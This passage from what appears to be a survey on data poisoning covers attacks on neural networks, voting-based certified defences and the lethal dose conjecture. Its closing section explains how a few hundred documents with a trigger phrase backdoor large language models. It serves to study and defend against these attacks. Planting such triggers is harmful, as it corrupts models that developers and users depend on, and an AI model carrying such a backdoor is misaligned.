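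One experiment compared a neural network that had ten hidden units with two linear classifiers on spam detection, using 54 word features and only 100 training emails. When the attacker controlled 15 percent of the training data (an ε of about 18 percent), the network's error rose to as much as 25 percent, compared with 30 percent for the linear classifiers. Poisoned points designed for a linear classifier also harmed the network, but less.

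The attack did much less on larger datasets. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) describes it as ineffective against neural networks, with a loss of accuracy below 1 percent. This differs from the spam result but agrees with later tests by Lu, Kamath and Yu in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), where the attack raised the error of two networks by 0.37 and 0.09 points on the full MNIST dataset with ε = 3 percent. They also found that, for a fixed ε, this attack and the one by Biggio and colleagues became weaker as the training set grew. A result from 100 emails may therefore greatly overstate the danger to a filter trained on thousands.

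### Producing all the poison at once

The back-gradient attack optimises one poisoned point at a time, and took 2,153 hours, or about three months, against the larger of the two MNIST networks. Lu and colleagues instead trained a second network that takes clean images with their labels and returns poisoned images with the same labels. This network takes one step to increase the defender's validation loss, allowing for how the defender's weights would respond. A simulated defender then takes 20 training steps on the mixed data, and the cycle repeats. At the end, another defender trains from scratch on the clean and poisoned images. This attack took 75 hours against the same MNIST network.

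The table gives the increase in test error, in points, at ε = 3 percent. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, and ResNet-18 is a deeper network of this kind.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean error | Label flips | Best other attack tested | 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 7.65% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| MNIST | Three-layer network | 1.96% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
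| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.87% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 30.56% | 0.45 | 1.13 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5.05% | 0.16 | 2.05 | 5.54 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack added more than one point of error per percent of poison in both cases, and it more than doubled ResNet-18's error. This is a strong attack by the standard used for SVMs. The increases on MNIST are less than one point per percent, but MNIST is hard to poison even when the classifier is linear. The best known attacks on an SVM that separates 1s from 7s add only 2.4 points. Some of the networks' apparent robustness may therefore come from the choice of dataset, and none of these tests uses a network on a dataset like Enron.

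Label flips had almost no effect on the networks, possibly because a network has enough weights to memorise a mislabelled image as an exception without changing its other predictions. The SVM described earlier, with an extra feature and weak regularisation, memorised its poisoned points in the same way.

The minimax attack of Steinhardt and colleagues also failed, and the convolutional network became 0.42 points more accurate. The attack maximises total training loss, which doesn't necessarily increase test error, even for an SVM.

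The poisoned images in the 2022 attack looked similar to clean ones and kept their original labels. The attackers in the SVM experiments could choose any label and any point that passed the filter, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. An attacker with that freedom might do more damage to a network than the 2022 attack did.

### Are the most harmful weights out of reach?

In 2023, Lu and colleagues asked whether these attacks were weak because nobody had optimised them well enough, or because a small amount of poisoned data cannot produce the most harmful weights. They compared the 2022 attack with one that changes a network's weights directly. On MNIST, the poisoned data changed the convolutional network's weights by 74 percent of their original size and raised its error by 1.1 points. Changing the weights directly by only 50 percent raised the error by 24.8 points. Much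 more harmful weights therefore exist closer to the clean ones, but the poisoning attack did not reach them.

The minimum poisoning fraction for linear classifiers, described earlier, has a counterpart for networks, because the last layer of a network is a linear classifier. Suppose there are two classes and the defender uses no regularisation and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the label times the score. Each point then pulls towards longer last-layer weights with strength m/(1 + e^m), which is at most 0.28. If the clean points pull towards shorter weights with an average strength of P, the attacker needs a poisoning fraction of at least P/0.28 to balance them.

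Suppose the target network misclassifies a tenth of the clean points, with m = −2, and classifies the rest correctly, with m = 4. Then P is about 0.11, and the attacker needs an ε of at least 40 percent. If ε is 3 percent, no choice of poisoned images can make training settle at these weights.

As with an SVM, the attacker can instead aim for smaller weights that give the same predictions. Dividing the last layer's weights by four changes m to −0.5 for the misclassified points and 1 for the others. The clean points then pull towards larger weights, so this argument no longer sets a minimum ε. For a linear classifier with unlimited feature values, any positive ε is enough. For a network, the pulls on the earlier layers also have to cancel, which may or may not be possible with a small ε. The argument explains why poisoning cannot reproduce every harmful change to the weights, but it does not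 limit the damage at 3 percent.

Lu and colleagues also used the idea to build an attack called Gradient Canceling. The attacker first finds harmful weights by overwriting those of a trained model, then searches for poisoned points whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at the harmful weights. They tested it on models ranging from logistic regression to residual networks such as ResNet-18, and report that it did significantly more damage than earlier attacks. An attacker can therefore cause larger increases than the modest ones in the table.

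It is unclear how much attacks on overall accuracy have advanced in 2025 and 2026. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) studies an attacker who only chooses which training examples the network sees first. On MNIST, choosing the first 75 examples raised the error after one pass through the data from 7.0 to 8.1 percent, and the network continued to learn afterwards. This attack would not work on an SVM trained to the minimum of its objective, because the order of the data does not affect that minimum.

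*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) shows that an attack can do serious harm with little effect on overall accuracy. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, which changed 0.5 percent of the training labels, made a classifier misclassify about 96 percent of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent. With 2 percent of the labels changed, overall accuracy fell to 86.4 percent. Trucks made up about 3 percent of the data, so misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points.

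### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A defender can get a guarantee without analysing the loss at all. In a method by Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, many models vote, and each poisoned point can influence only one of them:

1. The defender computes a number from each training example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. The remainder after dividing this number by k decides which of k parts the example goes into. This rule is called a hash.
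2. The defender sorts the examples in each part and trains one model on it, using a fixed random seed. The same part then always produces the same model.
3. Each model votes on the label of a new example, and the label with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the label that comes first in a fixed order wins.

The hash depends only on the example, so adding a point does not move any other point to a different part. The attacker may control the model trained on the poisoned part, but the other k − 1 models do not change. This holds for any kind of network and any poisoned point, however far it lies from the clean data. Sorting also makes the original order of the data irrelevant. By contrast, the certificates that Sosnin and colleagues compute by following the training steps assume that poisoning does not change the order.

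Suppose the defender divides the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 250 parts, and the models cast 150 votes for "ship", 60 for "truck" and 40 for other labels. In the worst case, each added point turns a vote for "ship" into a vote for "truck", which reduces the lead of 90 by 2. After 45 points, the vote is tied at 105 each. The fixed order breaks the tie, so the prediction survives 45 added points if "ship" comes before "truck" in that order, and 44 otherwise.

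This guarantee covers 45 of 50,000 points, or 0.09 percent, which is far below the 3 percent used in the attacks. To tolerate 3 percent, or 1,500 points, the defender would need at least 3,000 parts, because even a unanimous vote can withstand changes to at most half of the models. Each model would then train on about 17 images.

Levine and Feizi measured how many points an attacker could add or remove while the vote still classified at least half of the test images correctly. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column assumes that the attacker only adds points.

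| Dataset | Parts | Error of one model | Error of the vote | Points tolerated | As ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 23% | 4.2% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 6.6% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 44% | 29.8% | 9 | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 65% | 44.4% | 5 | 0.01% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 26% | 10.8% | 20 | 0.05% |

Splitting the training data into more parts helps only if the models trained on each part remain good enough. On MNIST, a model trained on 20 images is right half the time, and a vote among 3,000 such models is fairly accurate. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts lowers the accuracy and the number of adversarial points tolerated. The 150 correct votes in the worked example are therefore more than a typical CIFAR-10 image would get.

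The defense also greatly reduces accuracy. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 has a clean error of 5 percent on CIFAR-10, and its error reached 10.6 percent under the 2022 attack at ε = 3 percent. The 50-part vote has an error of 29.8 percent without any attack, although its individual models use an older network design. A defender concerned only with known attacks would do better with the undefended network.

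The certified figures hold even if the attacker chooses a new set of poisoned points for each test image, whereas an indiscriminate attacker has to use one set for all of them. In the worked example, the worst case requires that all 45 models trained on poisoned parts had voted for "ship". If those models had a typical mix of votes and all switched to "truck", the count would be about 123 to 94, and "ship" would still win. The attacker would need to corrupt about 66 models to change the result. This calculation is an illustration rather than a guarantee, because different images may share the same weak models.

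If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can learn features from all the images without using labels, and split only the labels among the models. On CIFAR-10, the vote then stayed correct for half of the test images even with 392 labels (0.8 percent) changed, and its error without an attack was 11 percent. A special version for MNIST-1-7 had an error of 4.5 percent, and changing up to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels could not alter any of its correct predictions. This probably works because the two digits are easy to separate without labels, so the models use labels only to name the two groups.

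Several later methods use the same idea. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each example contribute to several models in a fixed pattern, which improved the guarantees. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) discusses bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the data and gives guarantees that hold only with high probability. A variant called hash bagging is designed to protect the test set as a whole instead of each prediction separately.

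### The lethal dose conjecture

Larger certificates may require models that learn from less data. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) give several arguments for the limit of about N/n poisoned examples mentioned earlier, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean examples that the best learner needs for a given test point. They assume that the attacker knows the clean distribution and can add and remove examples.

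The intuition is that if a learner needs n examples and one in n is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn from will usually contain some poison. Wang and colleagues prove the rule for two extreme tasks. In one, the learner can already tell from the features which examples belong together, and only has to learn the name of each of k classes. It needs on the order of k examples, and the attacker can defeat it by changing about 1/k of the data. In the other, the learner has to memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs. It needs on the order of m examples, and the attacker has to change about 1/m of the data.

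They also give a more general argument, which resembles the earlier one about two explanations for one training set. Suppose two distributions are at a total variation distance of δ and give the test point different labels. Distinguishing them takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples, while an attacker can make one look like the other by changing a share δ of the data. If the task is hard because of the closest such pair, the number of examples needed is inversely related to the share of poisoned data that can be tolerated.

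However, this relationship can fail when labels are noisy. Suppose 55 percent of the messages of one kind are labelled spam and the rest legitimate. A learner that takes the majority label needs about 160 examples to be right with 90 percent probability. With 10,000 examples, the limit under the conjecture would therefore be about 60 poisoned ones, ignoring the constant factor, but an attacker has to add about 1,000 to overturn the majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows without limit as the split gets closer to even, so no constant factor can account for it. The conjecture therefore seems to need labels that are nearly free of noise, as they are in the image datasets.

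Where the rule does hold, voting is close to the best possible defence. If the defender splits N examples into parts of size n and trains a model on each, most of the N/n models classify the test point correctly, and the vote tolerates a number of poisoned points proportional to N/n. A better guarantee then requires a learner that needs fewer examples. Wang and colleagues achieved this by training on randomly altered copies of the images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed only half as much data for the same accuracy, so the defender could use twice as many parts and tolerate roughly twice as many poisoned points. On GTSRB, the number of poisoned points tolerated more than tripled. For the 50-part vote on CIFAR-10, doubling the figure still gives only about 18 points, or 0.04 percent of the training data.

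Ignoring constants, tolerating 3 percent poisoning requires a learner that can classify the test point after seeing about 33 clean examples. That is unrealistic for a network trained from scratch on photographs, but a classifier that uses features from a trusted pretrained network may be able to do it. The conjecture also concerns an attack on one chosen test point. If it overstates the danger of indiscriminate attacks, as Suya and colleagues argue, a defender may be able to keep overall accuracy high at poisoning fractions well above 1/n.

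### A fixed number of documents in language models

The best-known recent poisoning result for large language models concerns backdoors, not overall accuracy. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. Each contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model produced gibberish after the trigger but normal text otherwise.

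The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

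The attacker's choice of trigger helps to explain this. If the phrase never occurs in the clean data, no clean document contradicts what the model learns about it from the poisoned ones, however much clean data the developer adds. An attacker who wants to make the model worse at ordinary text lacks this advantage, because the clean data contain many examples of ordinary text. Their combined effect on the weights grows with the size of the dataset, so the attacker would have to add more poison to keep up. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much poison it takes to reduce overall accuracy.

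The backdoors also left other behaviour largely intact. In the fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned models did about as well on standard tests as models trained on clean data. The same was true of smaller classifiers in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, where backdoors worked on at least 96 percent of triggered images and accuracy on clean MNIST images changed by no more than 1.2 points. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) calculates the trade-off between how visible a trigger must be and how much of the data the attacker controls, using a simple model with two normally distributed classes.

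It is uncertain whether such backdoors would survive in a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training data persists through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

To guarantee by voting that 250 poisoned documents cannot change an answer, a developer would need at least 500 separately trained models that all agreed. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them would leave each model with only about 520 million to learn from.
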